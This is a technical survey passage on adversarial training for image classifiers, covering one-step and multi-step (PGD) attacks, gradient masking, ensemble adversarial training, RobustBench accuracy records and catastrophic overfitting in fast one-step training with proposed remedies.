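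During one-step training, FGSM becomes less effective against the network. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and compared its loss under FGSM and PGD. After 4,000 updates, the two attacks produced about the same loss at ε = 8/255, so FGSM was still a reasonable substitute for the worst case. After 60,000 updates, PGD produced a much higher loss. A larger FGSM step also no longer reliably raised the loss, as in the one-dimensional example. In a network trained on PGD examples, the gap in loss between the two attacks stayed small throughout training.

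### A random step before the gradient

If the sharp curvature lies close to the original image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built a randomised one-step attack on this idea, called R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), where z is random noise

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

The random step has size α and the gradient step has size ε − α, so the total change stays within the budget ε. The attack still computes only one gradient. The ImageNet experiments used a version that targets the least likely label, with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2.

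The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified. On clean images, the error was about 22% for both versions of Inception v3 and just under 20% for both versions of Inception ResNet v2. The last column gives the error under the strongest one-step attack that Tramèr and colleagues transferred from another network.

| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps | One step, transferred |
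|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 | 43.8 |
| Inception v3, one-step-trained | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 | 38.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step-trained | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 | 31.0 |

The plain one-step attack caused an error of 26.6% on the one-step-trained Inception v3, less than five percentage points above its error on clean images. Using half the perturbation budget for a random step raised the error to 64.8%. Against undefended networks, the random step added only 6 to 10 points.

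The comparison with two gradient steps is more surprising. Both attacks use a gradient for their second step, but the randomised attack starts with a random step, while the other starts by following the gradient at the original image. The random first step worked better against the one-step-trained Inception v3, so that network's gradient at the original image was a worse first step than a random direction. Against the one-step-trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps still beat the randomised attack by about four points.

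One-step changes computed on other networks, including undefended ones, fooled both one-step-trained networks more often than changes computed from the trained networks' own gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a slight version of this effect on MNIST. For an undefended network, attacks computed from its own gradients are normally more harmful. The success of the transferred attacks contradicts the claim by Kurakin and colleagues that resistance to one-step attacks would carry over to attackers without access to the model.

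One-step changes computed on the trained networks also fooled other networks less often. Changes computed on an undefended Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2% on another network, Inception v4, compared with 31.1% for changes computed on the one-step-trained version. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that training had weakened the attack as well as teaching one network to resist it. This evidence is less direct than the loss measurements, because the drop could have another cause. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, found that defended networks base their answers on different parts of an image from undefended ones, which would also make attacks transfer less well between them.

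Training on the randomised attack, R+FGSM, did not solve the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MNIST, the network classified over 90% of the images correctly under R+FGSM but only 18.0% under PGD with twenty steps. R+FGSM had exposed the weakness of networks trained without the random step, but it overestimated the robustness of a network trained on it. Tramèr and colleagues later added a note that Wong and colleagues made a similar attack work for training in 2020 by tuning the sizes of the two steps.

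Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, attribute the failure of one-step training to the small range of changes that one-step attacks can produce. FGSM moves each pixel up or down by the full budget ε, so every training example lies at a corner of the permitted region. R+FGSM adds only the possibility of leaving a pixel unchanged when its random first step, α, is half of ε. Training on these examples leaves most of the region untested.

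### Gradient masking

The degenerate minimum is a learned form of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish it from obfuscated gradients, where the developer's design necessarily breaks the attack. For instance, a defence may include an operation with no usable gradient, or randomise each input so that a single gradient is unreliable. In one-step training, the masking comes instead from the parameters that training finds.

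Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the budgets that the developers had set. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
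- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not fool the model on every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Kurakin's one-step-trained network shows some signs of gradient masking, but only under the one-step attack. One-step perturbations transferred from another network fooled it more often than those computed from its own gradients. A larger perturbation budget also made little difference, though this is weak evidence alone because the undefended network's accuracy hardly changed either. Under the iterative attack towards the least likely label, the trained network's accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, as it should when an attack is working. The masking therefore misled an attack that used only the gradient at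 the original image, but ten small steps were enough to get past it.

Masking can also inflate accuracy under PGD. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples that started from a large random change, up to six times the budget, before clipping the result back to the budget. With ordinary labels, accuracy under twenty-step PGD was zero. They then used label smoothing, which trains the network to be less certain. At the strongest setting, the target probability was 0.25 for the true label and about 0.08 for each of the other nine. Accuracy under PGD rose to around 75%, although the training attack still used a single gradient.

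Naseer and colleagues attribute this increase to masking. Label smoothing weakens the gradients close to the training images, so PGD gets little guidance there even though harmful changes still exist farther out. The effect was much smaller when they trained on ten-step attacks. They also found that two published defences with heavy label smoothing generally passed Athalye and colleagues' tests for the five warning signs of masking, but lost much of their apparent robustness under an attack guided by a second network. The absence of these signs therefore does not rule out masking.

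Another way to check robustness is to use an attack that needs no gradients, as Schwinn and colleagues did. Their attack compares the model's outputs at random nearby points to estimate which way to move. Networks trained on one-step attacks, including attacks with a random start, often resisted PGD but had no robustness against this attack. A high PGD score is therefore weak evidence of robustness when the network had one-step training with softened labels. For example, Wang and Zhang report 63.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD for a one-step method that alters both the image and the label, compared with 47.2% for multi-step training. A gradient-based attack alone cannot show how much of that gain is real.

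### Borrowing attacks from other networks

Training with a stronger attack, as Mądry and colleagues did, is one way to avoid the degenerate minimum, but it takes several gradient computations for every example. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which needs less computation. Many of its adversarial examples come from other networks whose parameters stay fixed. The network in training cannot weaken those attacks, because its parameters do not affect them. The method mixes sources of attack, but every adversarial example has the same perturbation type and comes from a one-step attack.

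They trained two versions of Inception v3 and one of Inception ResNet v2 on ImageNet. Each training batch went as follows:

1. Choose a source at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed networks.
2. Attack half of the 16 images with a single step towards the source's least likely label.
3. Update the network in training on the attacked and clean images together.

The fixed networks had ordinary training, with no defence. One Inception v3 network used two of them, and the other used three. Developers can compute the fixed networks' gradients once, in advance, and reuse them, so an update can take less computation on average than in ordinary one-step training. However, training took 280 passes through the data for the two Inception v3 networks, compared with 187 for Kurakin's.

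Tramèr and colleagues hoped that a network trained to resist attacks from a few fixed networks would also resist attacks from others. They supported this with a result from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and then used on another. Informally, a network that resists the fixed attacks used in training has bounded error under a future black-box attack, provided that the new attack is not "much stronger" on average.

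The formal version covers a network that trains only on examples from k fixed attacks. With probability at least 1 − p, the gap between its average loss on the training examples and its expected loss under the future attack is at most

d + 2R + O(√(ln(1/p) / N))

N is the number of training examples. R measures how easily this type of network can fit random patterns, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The last term also shrinks, so with enough data the bound depends mainly on d, the distance between the training attacks and the future attack.

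The quantity d is the average distance between the future attack and each of the k training attacks. Each distance compares how often two networks of the given type agree under the training attack with how often they agree under the future attack, and equals the largest difference over all such pairs of networks. d is small when the future attack separates good networks from bad ones in much the same way as the training attacks did. The theorem does not require the future attack to stay within the ℓ∞ budget, but an attack of another type may make d large.

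Developers cannot compute d in advance because it depends on an attack that nobody has yet seen, and an attacker has a strong incentive to look for one unlike the training attacks. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that strong guarantees seemed out of reach on ImageNet and relied on experiments instead. They computed changes on three networks not used in training, using one-step and multi-step methods, and tested 20 transferred attacks in all. The table gives each network's error in per cent, with ε = 16/256 for the attacks.

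| Network and training | Clean images | White-box, one step | Most harmful transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
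| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Ensemble training cut the highest error rate on transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34% for Inception v3, and from 34.5% to 27.0% for Inception ResNet v2. Clean accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points. Adding a third fixed network had almost no effect on the error rate on transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that more variety helped only marginally.

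Adding the third fixed network raised the white-box one-step error from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by the smaller share of training attacks that came from the network's own gradients, a quarter instead of a third. The one-step attack had also become a better test again, reaching 18% of the iterative attack's loss, close to the 19% for an undefended network. Part of the higher error therefore reflects a weakness that masking would have hidden.

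Less masking did not make the networks robust to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that the randomised one-step attack and the iterative attack towards the least likely label did about as much damage as before. They considered this acceptable for a defence against black-box attackers, because the successful white-box attacks transferred poorly. Athalye and colleagues left ensemble training out of their case study because it claimed only black-box security.

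The results on MNIST were less consistent. In one convolutional network, the worst error under 12 transferred attacks fell from 29.3% with ordinary one-step training to 14.5% with three fixed networks. In the fully connected network, the error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one fixed network and fell only to 29.8% with three.

Na and colleagues tried a related method, cascade adversarial training. They generated multi-step adversarial examples on one network and added them to the training data of a second, which also trained on its own one-step examples. Athalye and colleagues measured 15% accuracy for this defence on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, about half the usual 8/255. Training on a fixed set of multi-step examples from another network was therefore no substitute for running multi-step attacks on the network being trained.

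### Stronger transferred attacks

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 defences in the opening round of a public competition at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, where entrants submitted black-box attacks and defences. The organisers had chosen easy images, on which the model's accuracy was 97.9% without an attack and averaged 95.3% under the submitted attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so other entrants could compute attacks directly from its parameters. Most of the final defences built on it. The overall winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The defence with the best worst-case result randomly altered each image before passing it to the released network, and its accuracy stayed at or above 53.6% under every submitted attack.

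Tramèr and colleagues described attackers who repeatedly query the defended model but did not include them in these tests. If the model returns its confidence in each label, such an attacker can estimate the gradient by measuring how small changes to the input affect that confidence, and then use R+FGSM.

Better transfer attacks soon did much more damage without any queries. Dong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary attacks fit too closely to the parts of an image that the source network relies on. They therefore looked for a change that would still be harmful if the image moved by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be expensive, but a network responds in nearly the same way to small shifts. It is enough to compute one gradient and blur it with a fixed grid of weights W before taking the sign:

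x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∗ means that each entry becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, and θ belongs to the attacker's own network. Dong and colleagues combined this with other methods for improving transfer and tested the result on eight defences, including the three ensemble-trained networks. The best attack succeeded 82% of the time on average across the eight.

In a later revision of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues report that a 2020 attack by Wu and colleagues raised the error of every network in their ImageNet comparison to at least 78%. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 had classified 73% of images correctly under the worst of the original transferred attacks, but only 22% under the new one. Ensemble training still helped against the newer attacks compared with no defence, but accuracy was far lower than the first tests had suggested. The newer attacks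 were stronger because they were better at choosing changes that transfer, not because they used a larger budget or another perturbation type.

Success against these networks does not show how well a transfer attack works against stronger defences. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that recent black-box attacks had mostly been tested on weak defences, and argued that the conclusions from those tests do not hold for more robust models such as those on RobustBench.

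## Training against multi-step attacks

One-step training fails when the network lowers its training loss by causing the attack to produce weak adversarial examples. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues made this harder by training on examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several gradient steps instead of one. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks kept much of their accuracy under multi-step attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues had not achieved on ImageNet.

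### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues started from the property they wanted the network to have rather than from a particular attack. They aimed to minimise the average loss under the worst change to each input within the perturbation set S, an objective that one-step training only approximates. It combines an inner maximisation, the attacker's search for the worst change, with an outer minimisation over the network's parameters. Such problems belong to robust optimisation, which goes back to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

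A low enough worst-case loss would prevent every attack within S from succeeding, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the worst-case cross-entropy for an image is below 0.69, the true label keeps a probability above one half under every permitted change, so the network still classifies the image correctly. The worst-case loss is hard to compute because a neural network's loss can have many separate peaks within S.

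### The training loop

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. Each update went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack the current network on each image with PGD, using a random start and seven steps of size 2.
3. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, with their correct labels.

On MNIST, the attack used in training took 40 steps of size 0.01, with ε = 0.3. One random start per update was enough, because training passes through the data many times and each image gets a new start on every pass.

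The parameter update treats the attacked images as fixed, although the attack would find slightly different ones once the parameters change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this. If a single change δ* is the worst for an image and the loss is smooth, the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters is simply the slope at δ*:

∇_θ max L(θ, x + δ, y) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

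Suppose a model has one parameter θ and the attacker can make only two changes, A and B. The loss is (θ − 1)² under A and (θ + 0.5)² under B. At θ = 0 these losses are 1 and 0.25, so A is the worst case. The loss under A has slope −2 there, so training raises θ. At θ = 0.1 the losses are 0.81 and 0.36, so the worst-case loss has fallen.

If the attack had found only B, training would have lowered θ instead. At θ = −0.1, the loss under B has fallen to 0.16, but the loss under A has risen to 1.21. Training on a poor approximation of the worst case can therefore make a model more vulnerable.

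The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for neural networks. Common units have kinks where the slope is undefined, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on one. PGD may also stop at a peak in the loss that is not the highest in S. The theorem then applies only to a smaller region where that peak is the highest, so an update makes progress against the example PGD found but perhaps not against a worse one elsewhere. The loss on PGD examples did fall steadily during training, but the loss on FGSM examples also falls in one-step training, so the fall does not show that PGD comes close to the true worst case, as the argument requires.

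### Restarts from random points

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a handful of test images, starting from 100,000 random points for each image and continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, for both undefended and PGD-trained networks. The peaks were far apart, at about the distance expected between two random points in the permitted region. The loss seems to have many peaks of similar height, and a single run of PGD usually reaches one of them.

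Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where security is guaranteed only against attackers with limited computing power. They acknowledged that gradient-based attacks might miss isolated points with much higher loss.

Restarts still help an attacker somewhat. Under 100-step PGD, the MNIST network classified 91.8% of images correctly with one start and 89.3% with twenty. An attacker needs only one successful run per image, so a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the classification of an image that the network barely gets right. The conjecture has held up fairly well for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, lowered the public model's reported accuracy by only three percentage points.

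### Network size and the training attack

Mądry and colleagues also tested Kurakin and colleagues' suspicion that robustness needs a larger network. On CIFAR-10, they trained a standard residual network and one with layers ten times as wide, each in three ways. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly, with ε = 8 for the attacks.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
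|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | Clean images | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard width | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard width | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Ten times as wide | Clean images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Ten times as wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ten times as wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

Both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, a sign of label leaking, and misclassified every image under PGD. The wide network still scored 95.0% when the attack took a small random step before FGSM, so that attack did not expose the problem. PGD changes computed on a separately trained copy of the wide network also reduced the original's accuracy to zero, so an attacker did not need access to the model.

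The extra width raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, but its accuracy under twenty-step PGD by only 2.1. It did not improve the FGSM-trained network's accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10, then, whether a network resisted PGD at all depended on the training attack, and the extra width mainly improved accuracy on clean images.

Network size mattered more on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues began with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks learned to classify the attacked digits, and the larger the network, the lower its loss on those digits.

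Kurakin and colleagues were therefore right that multi-step training can require a larger network, but these experiments do not show that network size limited their results on ImageNet. Researchers have since made adversarial training work on ImageNet. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), for example, starts from pretrained networks and trains ImageNet classifiers to resist changes of up to 4/255.

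### The cost of the inner attack

Each attack step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. An ordinary training update needs one such pair of passes, so training against a k-step attack needs k + 1 pairs per update. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks needed 8 pairs per update, and their MNIST network needed 41.

The extra time is slightly less than this count implies, probably because an attack step does not need gradients for the parameters. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Because of this extra computation, researchers kept looking for one-step methods that would work.

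### What multi-step training protects against

PGD training largely fixed one-step training's failure against attacks that search the same perturbation set more thoroughly. Attacking with twenty steps instead of the seven used in training lowered the wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only about four percentage points.

The objective covers only the changes in S, so it gives no guarantee against larger budgets or other perturbation types. The learned defence can be very narrow. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of those set pixel values below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a black pixel that the attack brightens from 0 to 0.3 still comes out as zero. This works well against small changes to the pixels of a nearly black-and-white digit, but it offers no obvious protection if the attacker rotates the digit. Thresholds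 alone were not enough even against pixel changes. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

PGD training also lowered the wide CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Newer models lose less, but *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds that robust models have substantially lower clean accuracy than undefended models of the same or a similar architecture.

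### The CIFAR-10 record

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, was 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues set that record in 2024. The accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Mądry and colleagues' model scores 44.04% under the same attacks.

In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a slightly higher 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, but RobustBench did not list their model in April 2026. Another RobustBench entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the new operation reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

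AutoAttack's upper bounds on robust accuracy seem fairly tight for ordinary adversarially trained models. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoAttack with a larger pool of attacks on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Averaged over a range of ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack caused at least 98% of the accuracy loss caused by the best attack in the pool for each image. An attack outside the pool could still lower accuracy further.

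The record models still train on ten-step attacks, much as Mądry and colleagues did. The biggest change is the amount of training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and developers now add millions more from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The table lists RobustBench entries by the generated images they used. The first four share one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, and the last is a somewhat deeper version.

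| Year | Generated images | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 57.14 |
| 2021 | 1 million | 64.20 |
| 2021 | 100 million | 66.10 |
| 2023 | 50 million, from a better generator | 70.69 |
| 2024 | 300 million, from a better generator still | 73.71 |

The record is 29.7 percentage points above Mądry and colleagues' model. Developers gained the first 13.1 points through better training methods and larger networks, and the other 16.6 after they began adding generated images to the training data. This division is rough because the entries also differ in training time and other details.

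Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of data more cleanly by training one network design for the same number of passes on different mixtures of images. With only CIFAR-10's own images, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9%. With 90% generated images, it rose to 73.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. They used a vision transformer, a type of network that needs unusually large amounts of data, so the gain may be smaller for other designs.

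More data helps because multi-step training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while the training loss is still improving. Huang and colleagues describe generated images as arguably the most effective remedy so far. The method they build on needs no additional photographs because it trains its generator on CIFAR-10 itself.

Extra computation has brought smaller gains. Wu and colleagues trained their larger network for 10,000 passes instead of 2,000, which raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 72.17% to 74.97%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with a smaller network and more data while keeping to the computation used for the 2023 record. They needed a larger network and more computation to reach 73.71%.

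To predict how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and fitted a formula to their loss. For ideal generated images it reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays constant. The fit implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

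Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed those altered images to three members of their team and to GPT-4, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some had become ambiguous, and others looked like a different class. Assuming people would recognise every image the network got right, their average accuracy was about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three people are a small sample, but if their judgements are sound, the network's robust accuracy on the images that still match their labels is 79.49%.

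## Sudden collapse in fast one-step training

To avoid the extra computation of multi-step training, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to one-step training. They made it nearly as effective as PGD training by giving FGSM a random starting point and a carefully chosen step size. They also reported that a network trained this way may become fairly robust and then lose nearly all of its robustness within one epoch, a single pass through the training data. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

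### One step from a random start

For CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues used a budget ε of 8/255 and a step size α of 10/255. Each update goes as follows:

1. Draw a starting change δ at random, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at x + δ, and add α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)) to δ.
3. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the parameters to lower the loss on x + δ.

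This takes two gradient computations per update, compared with eight for seven-step PGD training. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM also began with a random step, but it moved every pixel by the same amount. Here the starting point can be anywhere in the permitted region.

The table gives the training time and the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that Wong and colleagues' networks classified correctly. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

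| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| FGSM, stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 | 7.9 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

The 46.1% matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a network that took almost 5,000 minutes to train. Most of the reduction in training time came from general methods for faster training, such as lower-precision arithmetic, rather than from the choice of attack. Every network in the table used these methods, which cut the time for PGD training to 69 minutes. With the same methods, one-step training was five to six times faster than PGD training but 4.6 percentage points less robust.

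The result also depends heavily on the step size. With a step of 16/255, every pixel reaches the limit of the budget wherever it started, and the network had no robustness. With a step of 10/255, only about five pixels in eight reach it. Wong and colleagues suspected that networks overfit when all the training changes lie at the corners of the permitted region, much as Schwinn and colleagues argued.

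Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by training with ten-step PGD and moving each final change to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so corners do no harm when they are found by a multi-step search.

They argued that the random start helps by making the change to the image shorter. A shorter change stays closer to the original image, where treating the loss as a straight line is more accurate. After clipping, a 10/255 step from a random start gives a change about as long, in the ℓ2 norm, as a 7/255 FGSM step. Training with plain FGSM gave 45.4% robust accuracy with a 7/255 step, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start, and 36.4% with the full 8/255 step. They stopped all three runs early, before any collapse.

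Shortening the perturbation only raises the budget at which training collapses. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255. The random start extended this to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

### What happens during a collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a CIFAR-10 network during FGSM training with a budget of 8/255. At first, FGSM was a good substitute for PGD, with average loss under PGD never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had reached the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described, where FGSM no longer finds the harmful changes.

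Small networks can also collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters. One filter was enough to make the loss bend sharply near the images.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated FGSM training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. About 16% of the images that the network had classified correctly under attack failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures tended to be images that the network had only narrowly classified correctly.

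In Pan's runs, the training attack and PGD gradually began to point in different directions over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, with their cosine similarity falling from 0.79 to 0.32. An epoch had about 380 batches, so a check once per epoch could easily miss this warning sign.

### Checking with PGD on held-out images

Clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack both rise during a collapse, so neither can be used to detect it. Developers can detect it by attacking held-out images with PGD after each epoch and comparing the resulting accuracy with accuracy under FGSM. If PGD accuracy falls sharply while FGSM accuracy holds or rises, the network has collapsed.

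Pan ran ten PGD steps on each of 1,000 held-out images. This takes about 10,000 gradient computations per epoch, roughly a tenth of what one-step training takes on the remaining 49,000 images. In healthy runs, PGD accuracy never fell more than 6.5 percentage points below its previous best. In the first abnormal epoch of each observed collapse, it was at least 9.6 points below. Pan therefore set the alarm at 8 points below the previous best.

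The check needs enough PGD steps to detect a collapse. After one collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD fooled the network on most images. Even ten steps were not enough in one of Pan's runs, where accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images although the network had lost its robustness on the test set. It is therefore sensible to test occasionally with AutoAttack as well.

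Once a collapse is detected, the simplest response is to return to an earlier copy of the network and stop training. This wastes part of the run. In the table above, stopping FGSM training early gave 38.9% robust accuracy but only 71.1% clean accuracy.

### Ways to prevent a collapse

**Straightening the loss.** Because FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty, GradAlign, for gradients that change direction near the image:

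L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

Here δ is the FGSM change, η is a random change within the budget, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two gradients point the same way and λ if they are at right angles. In the experiments, the penalty prevented collapse even at large budgets and brought one-step training close to ten-step PGD training.

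The penalty takes a lot of computation because training must compute how the parameters affect the gradients. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed more than twenty fast methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign took almost three times as long as plain FGSM training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it took longer than PGD training.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) tests substitutes for gradient alignment that need less computation. It first aligns the network's outputs instead of its gradients, then drops the alignment term and keeps only the random noise on the training images, with competitive results.

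De Jorge and colleagues (2022) drew the random start from a range wider than the budget and left out the clipping. Their method, N-FGSM, needs no extra gradients. Its success is evidence against the view that a random start helps only by making the change to the image smaller. When the noise covers twice the budget and the gradient step has size ε, a typical pixel changes by about 1.5ε, more than in plain FGSM. The wider spread of training changes must therefore help in some other way, perhaps by making it harder for the network to adapt to one particular step.

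**Penalising examples that the attack made easier.** An attack is meant to raise the loss, but near a collapse more and more attacked inputs have a lower loss than the originals, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. Lin and colleagues (2023) called such inputs abnormal adversarial examples and added a penalty to discourage them.

**Adapting the step size.** A collapsed network may resist an attack step of the size used in training but fail against a shorter one. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) varied the FGSM step on a collapsed CIFAR-10 network and found that accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The SORA method therefore estimates how far the attack can go before the loss stops rising.

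Let g be the gradient before the step, g′ the gradient after it, and p = sign(g) the direction of the step. The loss initially rises along p at a rate of ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of g. After a step of size α, the rate is p·g′. If the rate changes steadily, as it does when the loss follows a parabola, the loss peaks at a step size of

α* = α / (1 − v), where v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

If the rate has halved by the end of the step, v is 0.5 and the peak lies twice as far away. If the loss is a straight line, v is 1 and there is no peak, so SORA uses its maximum step size of 2ε.

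In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a fixed 0.02 and uses a running average of v from earlier batches. With ε = 8/255, α* is at its maximum whenever v is above about 0.68, and shrinks to about 5/255 when v reaches zero. SORA then draws a separate step size between zero and α* for each pixel value. Training already computes g to make the attack, and g′ takes little extra compute because the parameter update already computes most of it.

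A drop in the cosine similarity between the same two gradients can be an early sign of collapse. Teymourian and colleagues measured this similarity, which they call PertAlign. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

The degenerate minimum explains why one-step training can fail to correct a collapsed network. Researchers have since studied what such a network has lost, what it relies on instead, and how training causes the collapse.

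In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) study features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They measured how much each feature contributed to the score of each class on attacked images, then added up the similarities between classes. For a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, this sharing score was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training. For a one-step-trained network, it was 2.1 after the collapse. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is one of the mechanisms behind the collapse.

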